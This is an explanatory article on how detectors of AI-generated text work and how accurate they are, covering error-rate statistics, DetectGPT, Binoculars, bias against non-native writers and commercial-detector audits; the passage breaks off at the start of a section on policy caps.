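# Telling human-made from AI-generated text, images and code: how detectors work, how accurate they are, and where they fail

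## The task and how its errors are counted

AI-content detection means judging from a finished text, image or piece of code whether a person or a generative model made it. A generator is a model that produces such works, such as the language model behind ChatGPT or an image model that turns a description into a picture. A detector is a program that scores how likely a work is to be a generator's output. A small industry of detector companies grew up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and teachers, journals, conferences and web platforms now use their products to check other people's work.

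### Two hypotheses and one finished work

A detector has to infer how a work was made from the work alone. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, likens this to Alan Turing's imitation game played backwards. Turing's interrogator could choose each question based on earlier answers, but a detector gets only a fixed string of words or grid of pixels.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat detection as a statistical test in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*. A text X is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. P is the probability distribution of texts that people write, and Q is the distribution of texts that language models write, with all the models mixed together. The null hypothesis is that X came from P, and the alternative is that it came from Q. The detector computes a score S from X. If S is above a threshold c, the user rejects the null hypothesis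 and flags the text as AI-generated. Nobody knows P or Q, so detectors use substitutes, which they learn from labelled examples or compute from a language model's word probabilities. Some errors come from bad substitutes, and others occur because either a person or a model could have written the same text.

Both hypotheses concern a kind of source, not a particular person. Schnell separates four claims that people tend to conflate: a passage resembles model output, a model produced it, a particular student used a model, and that student broke a rule. Each later claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it, and a detector can help with the first two at most.

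### Scores and thresholds

A detector score of 98% could mean a 98% chance that a model wrote the text, but Schnell lists other possibilities, among them a rescaled model output, a percentile in some reference collection, or the fraction of sentences that look AI-written. Scores from different detectors also don't share a scale. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports false alarm rates for eight detectors on the human-written texts of RAID, a public benchmark. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates range from 0% to 99.3%.

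So the threshold matters as much as the score. Take an imaginary detector whose scores form a bell curve for each kind of essay, centred on 0 for human essays and on 2.5 for AI-generated ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The curves overlap, and wherever the user draws the line, some essays fall on the wrong side of it. With 1,000 essays of each kind:

| Threshold | Human essays flagged | AI essays flagged | AI essays missed | Accuracy |
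|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 106 | 894 | 106 | 89% |
| 2.00 | 23 | 691 | 309 | 83% |
| 2.33 | 10 | 567 | 433 | 78% |
| 3.09 | 1 | 278 | 722 | 64% |

The false-positive rate is the share of human-made works that the detector flags, which is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, at a threshold of 2.33. Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of AI-generated works that it flags, about 57% in the same row. The false-negative rate is the share of AI-generated works that it misses, the remaining 43%. Accuracy is the share of all works, human-made and AI-generated, that the detector classifies correctly.

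### Why a good average can hide a poor detector

Accuracy is highest in the top row, where the detector flags more than one in ten human essays, because accuracy counts a false accusation and a miss equally. Few teachers or editors would do the same. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of AI-generated works in the test. If 1% of the essays are AI-generated, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. *Glimpse* (2024), which reports accuracy for some of its experiments, warns that the measure works well only with equal numbers of human and AI-generated texts.

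AUC, short for "area under the curve" and often written AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random AI-generated work scores higher than a random human-made one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The imaginary detector has a high AUC of 0.96, but its recall is 57% at a 1% false-positive rate and 28% at 0.1%.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it (AUC) is the mean recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1%, the only ones that someone afraid of false accusations can use, make up a hundredth of that range, so a detector could catch nothing there and still reach an AUC of 0.99. Real detectors show milder forms of this. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports one with an AUC of 0.89 on a task where its recall at a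 1% false-positive rate was under 20%.

*The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) uses two hypothetical detectors to show that equal average accuracy can hide a difference in how reliable individual flags are. The first identifies 1% of AI-generated texts perfectly and guesses at random on the rest. The second is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Both have the same average accuracy (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505), but a flag from the first detector's perfect 1% is solid evidence, while none of the second detector's flags are reliable enough to act on.

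Recent studies therefore tend to measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The tester picks a tolerable rate, sets the threshold so that only that share of human works scores above it, and then counts how many AI-generated works the detector catches. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, set their threshold to flag 1% of 30,925 reserved human abstracts. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, whose study Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* describes, propose the same rule for institutions, which would cap the share of human writing flagged, for instance at 0.5%, and compare detectors under that cap.

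Some test sets contain only generated works. Accuracy on such a set is the same as recall, because every correct answer is a flag, and a program that flags everything scores 100%. AUC cannot be calculated, since there are no human works to rank against the generated ones. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, gives no AUC for five of its 18 test sets because each lacked either human or generated works.

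### From error rates to wrong flags

Tests of a detector measure how often it flags works whose origin is known. To work out from those rates how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-generated, a teacher also needs the base rate, the share of all the works checked that are AI-generated.

Suppose the teacher runs 1,000 essays through a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If 10% of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 9 of the 900 human essays. Of its 99 flags, 9 are wrong, or about 9%.

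If only 1% of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with the same error rates flags 9 of the 10 AI-written essays and, on average, 9.9 of the 990 human-written ones (1%). About 52% of its flags (9.9 of 18.9) are therefore wrong and fall on people who wrote their own essays.

With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + br].

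When the base rate b is small, the share of flags that are right depends mostly on the false-positive rate f. In Schnell's example, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 95%, only about 16% of the flags are right at a base rate of 1%, compared with 95% at a base rate of 50%. A stricter threshold can raise that share, but it lowers recall. In a pool with 1% AI essays, raising the imaginary detector's threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 cuts the wrong flags from almost two thirds of the total to about a quarter and halves the recall.

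Base rates vary widely between settings. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports that 56% of the 2025 applicants to an American master's program submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly AI-written. At a base rate of 24%, about 3% of the flags from the teacher's detector would be wrong.

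The share of works flagged can differ from the base rate. In the pool with 10 AI essays, the detector flagged 1.89% of the total, nearly twice the true share of 1%. If q is the flagged share, then q = br + (1 − b)f, and solving for b gives (q − f)/(r − f), which recovers the 1%. Visokay and colleagues use a much more elaborate version of this correction, with false-positive rates that vary by language, type of domain and text length. Without it, their detector's results would have implied that there was a good deal of AI text on the web before 2022, when there was hardly any.

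The chance of a false flag also rises with the number of texts checked and the number of detectors used. The applicants in the study by Isley and colleagues each wrote five essays. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per essay and its errors are independent, an applicant who wrote all five unaided has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵). Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors on the same abstracts, each set to a false-positive rate of 1%, and 11.9% of the human abstracts received at least one flag. Independent errors would have made it about 21%, but some of the detectors wrongly flagged the same abstracts.

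### What a test without errors allows

Measuring a small false-positive rate takes many human-made works. If a detector flags none of n such works, its true false-positive rate π could still be above zero, because the chance of no flags in n independent trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for side effects in small medical trials. For n above about 30, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

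A detector that flags none of 100 human essays could therefore still have a false-flag rate of up to 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 essays with no false flags, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) sets its thresholds for a 0.1% rate on 3,000 human documents, so each threshold depends on about three documents. It then checks each detector on 7,521 other human documents and requires only that the upper bound stay within 1% in every category of text. The smallest category has 521 human reviews, so its bound would be 0.57% even with no false flags.

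Nakajima and Mizuno found that a commercial detector wrongly flagged one of 5,000 abstracts, a rate of 0.02%. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%. With no errors, its upper limit would have been about 0.07%.

This all assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand essays by twenty students are not a thousand independent trials, because a student whose style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again. When Nakajima and Mizuno compute intervals for misses by discipline, they resample whole papers, keeping all 23 rewrites of each paper together. The bound also applies only to the kind of writing tested, so no false alarms on 3,000 news articles is poor evidence of how often a detector would flag schoolchildren's writing.

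### Where the labels come from

To count errors, testers need to know the true origin of every work in the test set. For human works, they usually rely on the date. Zhou and colleagues keep only human texts from before November 2022, and Nakajima and Mizuno take abstracts from 2009 to 2018. Isley and colleagues used application essays from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part. The detector flagged virtually none of them, which is good evidence of a low false-positive rate on that kind of essay.

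After 2022, a publication date no longer guarantees that a person wrote the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran two commercial detectors on published abstracts. Neither flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but one flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and the other flagged 8.9%. The later flags may be errors, or the researchers may have used AI, and there is no way to tell from the abstracts alone. Testers therefore measure the false positive rate on old writing and assume it is the same for new writing. Visokay and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the error rates in their model change after the early years.

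AI-generated works are easier to certify because the tester makes them. Jabarian and Imas collected about 2,000 human passages and prompted four language models to write similar ones. Nakajima and Mizuno had each model reduce an abstract to its key points and then write a new abstract from them. Matching topics this way keeps a detector from telling the texts apart by subject, but smaller differences, such as formatting, can remain. Nakajima and Mizuno's human abstracts came from an index that used straight quotation marks and wrote CO(2), while the models produced curved quotation marks and proper subscripts. They converted all the text to the plain forms before training their detectors.

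Testers cannot easily measure recall on the AI text that people actually submit. Isley and colleagues had no record of which applicants had used a model, so they could not count misses, and they think their 56% figure is probably too low.

### Mixed works

A mixed work contains wording, pixels or code from both a person and a generator, such as an essay with two generated paragraphs, a photograph with a generated sky, or a program half written by a model. It fits neither of the two hypotheses, since it came from neither P nor Q. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) argues that a single label for a whole document is too coarse in such cases, and tries to label each token.

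In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) logged every insertion, deletion and prompt by 99 people writing with access to an AI model. The 362 texts they kept averaged about 51% AI-written tokens and about 23 switches between human and AI wording. Labelling such a text "AI" or "human" requires a threshold, τ, which is the minimum share of AI tokens for a text to count as AI-generated. A text with 40% AI tokens is AI-generated if τ is 10% and human if τ is 50%. Most test sets don't state τ, and in two that Dycke and colleagues examined, some texts labelled "AI" contained no AI tokens.

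How a study labels human text edited by AI can determine whether a detector's flags count as errors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, one commercial detector flagged between 64% and 80% of human abstracts that a model had lightly edited. That is a very high false-positive rate if the abstracts are labelled human, but decent recall if they are labelled AI. Perrone and Romano (2026) avoid this problem in *ARB* by putting human text that a model has rewritten in its own class and reporting recall on it separately from recall on text that a model wrote from scratch.

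## DetectGPT and Binoculars: detecting text from word probabilities

Some detectors run a passage through an ordinary language model and compute a score from the probability of each word. Researchers call them zero-shot detectors because they need no training on labelled examples of human and AI text.

### From word probabilities to perplexity

A language model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A program can also use the same model to score a finished text by any writer, by looking up the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it.

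Here are invented probabilities for the last four words of "She made a cup of tea":

| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She made | a | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| She made a | cup | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| She made a cup | of | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| She made a cup of | tea | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.0045, and its logarithm, about −5.4, is the log-likelihood. Programs add logarithms because the product for a whole essay would be too small for a computer to store. Log-likelihood falls as a text gets longer, so detectors usually divide it by the number of tokens, L. Perplexity reverses the sign of that average and undoes the logarithm:

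perplexity = exp[−(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)]

The perplexity of the tea sentence is exp(5.4/4), or about 3.9, roughly what it would be if each word were one of four equally likely options. If the sentence had ended in "gravel", with a probability of 0.00001, its perplexity would have been about 58.

Generated text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because people use unlikely words more often than generators do. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) measured the gap with GPT-2 and other small models. The median perplexity of answers by ChatGPT and by Mistral-7B, an open model, was 24% to 45% of the median for human answers from the same collections. The simplest zero-shot detector therefore flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold.

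### DetectGPT

Perplexity also depends on the subject. A generated paragraph about a rare disease can have a higher perplexity than a birthday message that a person wrote. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each passage with slightly altered copies of itself, which share its subject. Their method has five steps:

1. Blank out random two-word spans until 15% of the passage's words are missing.
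2. Have T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text, write new words into the blanks.
3. Repeat this about 100 times to get 100 altered copies.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of the original and of every copy under the language model suspected of writing the passage.
5. Subtract the copies' mean from the original's value, divide by the copies' standard deviation, and flag the passage if the result is above a threshold.

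As a formula, the score is

d(x) = [log p(x) − mean of log p(x̃)] / s,

where x is the passage, x̃ stands for the altered copies and s is the standard deviation of their log-likelihoods. Suppose a generated passage has a log-likelihood of −200 and its copies average −212, with a standard deviation of 4. Its score is 3. A human passage at −240 whose copies average −241, with the same standard deviation, scores 0.25.

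DetectGPT relies on the hypothesis that a generator tends to produce wording to which it gives a high probability. T5's substitutes may be just as good English, but the generator would have been less likely to produce them, so almost any change to generated text lowers the log-likelihood. People choose words for other reasons, so a change to human text can raise the log-likelihood about as easily as lower it. Generated text should therefore be near a local peak of the model's probability function, while human text need not be.

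Mitchell and colleagues link the score to curvature. Imagine each passage as a point in a smooth space of meanings, with f as the log-likelihood and z as a small random step. To second order,

f(x + z) ≈ f(x) + z·∇f(x) + ½ zᵀHz,

where ∇f is the slope and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If steps in opposite directions are equally likely, the slope term averages to zero. With independent components of variance 1, the average of zᵀHz is the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. The average drop, f(x) minus the mean of f(x + z), is then about −½ times the trace. A large drop means that the function curves downwards around x, as it does at the top of a hill.

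This only works if the altered copies are still sensible text. Random words lower the probability of any passage, whether a human or an AI wrote it, and detection was poor when Mitchell and colleagues used them to fill the gaps. Filling the gaps with larger versions of T5 gave better results.

DetectGPT's main test used news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories written by people. Five open models, ranging from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion), continued the first 30 tokens of each text. DetectGPT's AUC averaged 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia text and 0.97 on stories. The best older method, which averages the logarithm of each word's rank among the likely next words, reached 0.87, 0.87 and 0.96. On the much larger GPT-3, DetectGPT's AUC was between 0.84 and 0.87.

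DetectGPT had a large advantage in these tests because it scored each passage with the model that might have written it. Detection got worse when Mitchell and colleagues used one model to score text from another. A teacher rarely knows which model a student might have used, and some companies, including OpenAI with ChatGPT, did not let outsiders compute the probabilities their models assign to a given text.

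### Fast-DetectGPT's shortcut

DetectGPT is also slow. Changing one word changes the context of every later word, so the scoring model has to process each of the 100 copies separately. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the original context fixed. At each position, the model already provides a probability for every possible next word, and the detector compares the actual word's probability with those of the alternatives.

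Suppose the only candidates after "She made a cup of" are "tea" with a probability of 0.5, "coffee" with 0.4 and "cocoa" with 0.1. A word drawn at random from this distribution has an average log-probability of −0.94. "Tea", at −0.69, is 0.25 above the average, while "cocoa", at −2.30, is 1.36 below it. Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences over the whole passage and divides by the standard deviation that random draws would produce:

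d(x) = [log p(x) − μ] / σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood when a program redraws each word independently, given the original words before it. The program can estimate them from 10,000 random draws or calculate them exactly. If the same model both draws and scores the words, one pass over the text is enough.

In tests by Bao and colleagues, human passages scored close to 0 and generated ones around 3. Human text should score near 0 if the model predicts people's writing well, because its probabilities then match how often people use each word in a given context. Generated text scores higher if the generator picks its most likely words more often than their probabilities imply. Common settings cause this, for example by discarding all but the 40 most likely words at each step. Mitchell and colleagues found that generated text was on average easier to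 detect under such settings.

On a set of news passages from five models, the shortcut cut the computing time from about 22 hours to about 4 minutes, a factor of 340. It also improved accuracy, most of all when the generator was not available for scoring. Bao and colleagues used two small open models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, as stand-ins and tested 150 generated texts of each kind from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table gives the average AUC over news, stories and biomedical answers:

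| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When DetectGPT scored text with a model other than the one that generated it, it did worse than the simple log-likelihood it was meant to improve on. DetectGPT relies on local peaks in the generator's probability function, and another model's function may not have peaks in the same places.

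Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected 89% of GPT-4's stories, but only when Bao and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of up to 10%. The test used about 150 human stories, so a 1% rate means wrongly flagging one or two of them and is a rough estimate.

### Binoculars and the missing prompt

A detector normally has only the answer, not the prompt that produced it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call the resulting difficulty the capybara problem, after a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are likely given that request but a strange pair without it, so the answer has a high perplexity and looks human. A prompt can also make perplexity very low, whether a person or a model writes the answer. For example, anyone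 asked to continue "1, 2, 3" will probably write "4, 5, 6".

Binoculars corrects for this by estimating how surprising any continuation would be at each point in the text. It uses two closely related language models, an "observer" and a "performer", with the same vocabulary of tokens. At position i, let pᵢ(v) be the probability that the observer gives to token v, and qᵢ(v) the performer's probability for it. The score is a ratio:

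B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log qᵢ(actual token)

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)

The numerator measures how improbable the actual words are under the performer's predictions. The denominator measures how improbable words drawn from the observer's predictions would be under the performer's. After an odd phrase about a capybara, both models spread their probability over many possible words, so the denominator rises too. A low ratio means the words are more predictable than expected at such unpredictable points, and Binoculars flags the text. This should separate people from generators as long as the two models resemble each other and other generators more than any of them resembles a person.

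Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. GPT-4's paragraph on the astrophysicist capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and generated text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. The score was below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars classified the paragraph as machine-generated. DetectGPT classified it as human.

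Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar correction. When it draws words from one model and scores them with another, its μ is the log-cross-perplexity multiplied by −L. In that case, both detectors compare the actual surprise with the expected surprise, Fast-DetectGPT as a scaled difference and Binoculars as a ratio.

In tests on news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any of ChatGPT's writing. With a fixed threshold, it also detected 92% of a collection of GPT-3 answers and just under 90% of GPT-4 answers. Asking LLaMA-2 to write like a pirate lowered recall by only one percentage point. In languages that the Falcon models handle poorly, such as Urdu, false positives stayed rare but Binoculars missed much of the generated text.

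Confirming a false-positive rate as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 human texts with none flagged as AI-generated. Hans and colleagues also excluded deliberate evasion from their tests, and rewriting AI-generated text can substantially weaken detectors of this kind.

### How these detectors stand in 2026

*Detecting the Machine*, published in March 2026, directly compares plain perplexity with trained detectors. Baidya and colleagues used 23,363 pairs of human and ChatGPT answers and 15,000 pairs of human and Mistral-7B answers. They matched the human and AI answers for length because models tend to write longer answers, and a detector could otherwise learn to classify by length.

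Perplexity alone gave AUCs between 0.89 and 0.93. The size of the scoring model hardly mattered. On the ChatGPT set, the smallest GPT-2 did slightly better than a version 13 times its size. Even with the best threshold for each set, accuracy was between 82% and 89%.

Detectors that Baidya and colleagues trained on labelled examples did better on texts similar to the training texts. The best, built on a language model called RoBERTa, had an AUC above 0.999 on new texts from its training collection and about 0.97 on the other collection. Perplexity needs no training set and performed similarly on both collections, but in this study it was not more accurate than RoBERTa. It matched or beat some of the other trained detectors when they were tested on the collection they weren't trained on. The AUC of one of them, DeBERTa, fell from 0.99 to 0.88.

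Baidya and colleagues also tried subtracting a small model's log-likelihood from a large one's. This was no better than guessing on ChatGPT's answers (AUC 0.50) and reached an AUC of 0.69 on Mistral's. Comparing two models evidently does not by itself explain the results of Binoculars, which uses the second model to estimate how predictable the text is at each point.

Another experiment asked models directly whether a text was AI-generated. Mistral-7B had an AUC of only 0.36 to 0.54 when judging answers it had written itself. DetectGPT, by contrast, works best when it scores a text using the probabilities of the model that wrote it. An AUC of 0.36 is worse than guessing, and may be due to a fault in how the experiment turned the model's judgments into scores. Baidya and colleagues found and fixed such a fault for another model, Llama 2.

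The benchmark's two main generators are older models, though the benchmark itself is recent. In other work from 2026, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are mostly baselines for newer methods. *SPADE* (2026) runs both with the original Falcon pair and with newer pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, and *CrisisFake* (2026) includes Binoculars in a benchmark of social media posts about disasters. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compares Binoculars with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing its weights. The probe did at least as well as Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings. The recall figures from 2023 and 2024 are still good evidence about ChatGPT, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as they were then, but they don't measure how much text from later generators these detectors would catch.

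### Why plain human prose gets flagged

Probability-based detectors measure how predictable a text is, so they can mistake predictable human writing for AI output. The clearest cases are famous passages that a model has seen many times in training. The US Constitution gets a Binoculars score of 0.76, well inside the AI range, and Hans and colleagues found that three of 11 famous texts scored in that range.

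Stock phrases cause a milder version of the same problem. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) found identical sentences in human and generated collections, typically simple statements or set expressions such as "Thank you for your letter". These sentences reduce the evidence available to a detector, so it needs more text. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a share α of the sentences in a generated text could equally have come from a person, and sentences are independent, the best possible detector needs a text whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − α)². At α = 30%, that roughly doubles the number of sentences.

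Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) present the best-known evidence of harm to human writers in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023 they ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them.

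The detectors' average false-positive rate on the TOEFL essays was 61.22% in the preprint and 61.3% in the published version, as reported in Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’*. Their average rate on the American essays was about 5%. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, which suggested that a limited vocabulary caused the false positives.

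Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. When it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average rate fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7%. The drop is the better evidence, because detectors flagged fewer essays even though ChatGPT's edits should have made them look more AI-generated. The rise is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had supplied some of the words.

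The study was small, as its authors acknowledge. It did not include DetectGPT, and most of the detectors it tested relied on GPT-2. The two groups of writers also differed in more than their first language, because one set of texts came from language-test essays on a Chinese forum and the other from American schoolwork. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* argues that a rigid task, strict editorial rules or a template can make anyone's writing look more AI-generated to detectors.

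### Later tests on non-native writers

Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays that learners of English had posted to a website for feedback, and on grammar-corrected versions of the same essays. It correctly classified 99.67% of each set as human-written, a false-positive rate of 0.33%, far below the rates in Liang's study. The corrections barely changed the distribution of scores, so grammatical mistakes were not an important cause of flags in this sample. However, the test included no essays by native speakers for comparison.

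In a much larger test, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on almost 105,000 documents, before and after a native speaker edited each one (*Style as a Confound*). Non-native writers had sent the documents to an editing service between 2018 and 2022, and most were academic papers or application essays. Average log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of the unedited documents as AI-generated, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and Binoculars 0.0%.

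These rates depend heavily on the threshold. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all. A detector that flags 99.8% of human documents at that threshold would probably flag most documents by native writers too. The test contained no AI-generated documents, so the 0.0% for Binoculars does not show whether it would have caught any at the same threshold.

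The effect of editing is more informative, because author and content stay the same. After professional editing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 31.6% of the documents, 6.4 percentage points more than before, while the rate for Binoculars rose only to 0.1%. If non-native English were the main problem, editing should have lowered these rates. A likely explanation is that two features of non-native writing have opposite effects on perplexity. A small vocabulary makes the next word easier to predict, while unusual phrasing and mistakes make it harder. ChatGPT's edits in Liang's study made the vocabulary richer, whereas professional editors mostly replaced unusual wording with standard wording.

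Researchers disagree about how general the bias is. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that Liang's dataset was small and points to later evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* notes that audits have repeatedly found higher false-positive rates for these writers. Both can be right, since the audits cover different detectors, thresholds and kinds of writing. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for detector bias, allows a fairer comparison than Liang and colleagues could make. It includes essays from standardised American writing tests and records which students were still learning English, so a tester can compare learners with other students who took the same kind of test.

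*Amplifying, Not Learning* argues that detectors recognise AI text by how typical it is, and so penalise some human writers whose prose is also typical. If that is right, neither retraining a detector nor correcting how it treats each text can fully remove the bias without losing the signal used for detection. Binoculars' low false-positive rates on learners' writing show that a strict enough threshold can still keep the number of people affected small, though the detector then misses more AI text.

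## Trained text detectors and the audits of 2025 and 2026

Unlike DetectGPT and Binoculars, which apply a fixed formula to word probabilities, a trained detector learns from labelled examples to tell human text from AI text. In audits from 2025 and 2026, the best commercial detectors rarely flagged human writing as AI, but they missed a lot of AI text when the generator imitated a particular writer or reworked a real scientific abstract.

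### Training Pangram

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company trained Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram is a transformer, the same general type of neural network as a language model, and it reads a text and outputs a number between 0 and 1. During training, a program compares that number with the right answer (0 for human, 1 for AI) and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

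The human texts came from a pool of about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, more than half of them reviews. For each human text in the training set, a language model wrote a counterpart, which Emi and Spero call a synthetic mirror. It matched the human text in topic and length so that the detector could not use either to tell the two apart. For a review, the prompt included the star rating, the name of the business and the length. For an essay, the model first suggested a title for the human version, then wrote a new essay of the same length under that title. Emi and Spero also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the network would otherwise rely on them almost entirely.

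Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples per type of text, and even 100,000 per type did not push it above 98%. Emi and Spero think this is because most texts are too easy. With the usual loss function, the size of the correction depends on the gap between the network's output and the right answer. A human review that the network scores at 0.01 therefore teaches it almost nothing, while one that it scores at 0.9 counts for about 90 times as much. Random sampling turns up few of these difficult reviews, so Emi and Spero search for them:

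1. Train a network on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors, about 360,000 texts in all.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags.
3. Take up to 10,000 of these false positives from each type of text and have language models write a mirror of each.
4. Add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set, and retrain.
5. Repeat until the new network is no better than the last.

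This is called hard-negative mining, where a "negative" is a text whose correct label is human. The new mirrors are needed because a network trained only on the wrongly flagged human texts could learn to label anything similar as human, including AI text in the same style.

Emi and Spero kept about 4 million human documents out of this process to measure the result. The false-positive rate on them fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and on Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%. These are a vendor's own figures, and the documents came from the same sources as the training texts. They report a rate of 0.8%, 40 times the average, on emails from the energy company Enron, a type of writing they had left out of training. After they added emails to the training set, Pangram made no errors on 1,000 other emails.

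The training pool also contained 165,000 texts by learners of English. Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays on which Liang and colleagues had found an average false-positive rate of 61%. It also flagged none of 3,907 school essays by learners of English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. The TOEFL result alone is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 3.2%, but the school essays bring the upper bound below 0.1%. Emi and Spero say they kept the TOEFL essays out of training, but do not say this about the two larger collections.

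### An audit with 1,992 human passages

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram and three other detectors without any stated tie to their makers. Their 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, comprised 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage, which made 7,968 AI passages. With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, the error rates were:

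| Detector | Human flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Opus 4 missed | Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

OpenAI's free RoBERTa detector, trained on the output of GPT-2, catches nearly all AI text only because it flags nearly everything. Pangram and GPTZero missed AI text at similar rates, though GPTZero did better on three of the four generators.

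Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. Depending on the genre, Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of the human ones as AI, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Pangram's worst miss rate was 22%, on news items by Claude Opus 4, but the fractions imply that it missed two of only nine. Originality.ai rejected many short passages outright. Some of the short AI passages were poor test material. For example, Jabarian and Imas print one in which Claude Sonnet 4 refuses to make a joke about dwarfism, and few people would mistake it for a human's blog post.

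Jabarian and Imas also ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a rewriting tool. Depending on the generator and genre, Pangram then missed 0% to 5% of the passages, Originality.ai 2% to 21%, and GPTZero 26% to 77%.

### The policy cap

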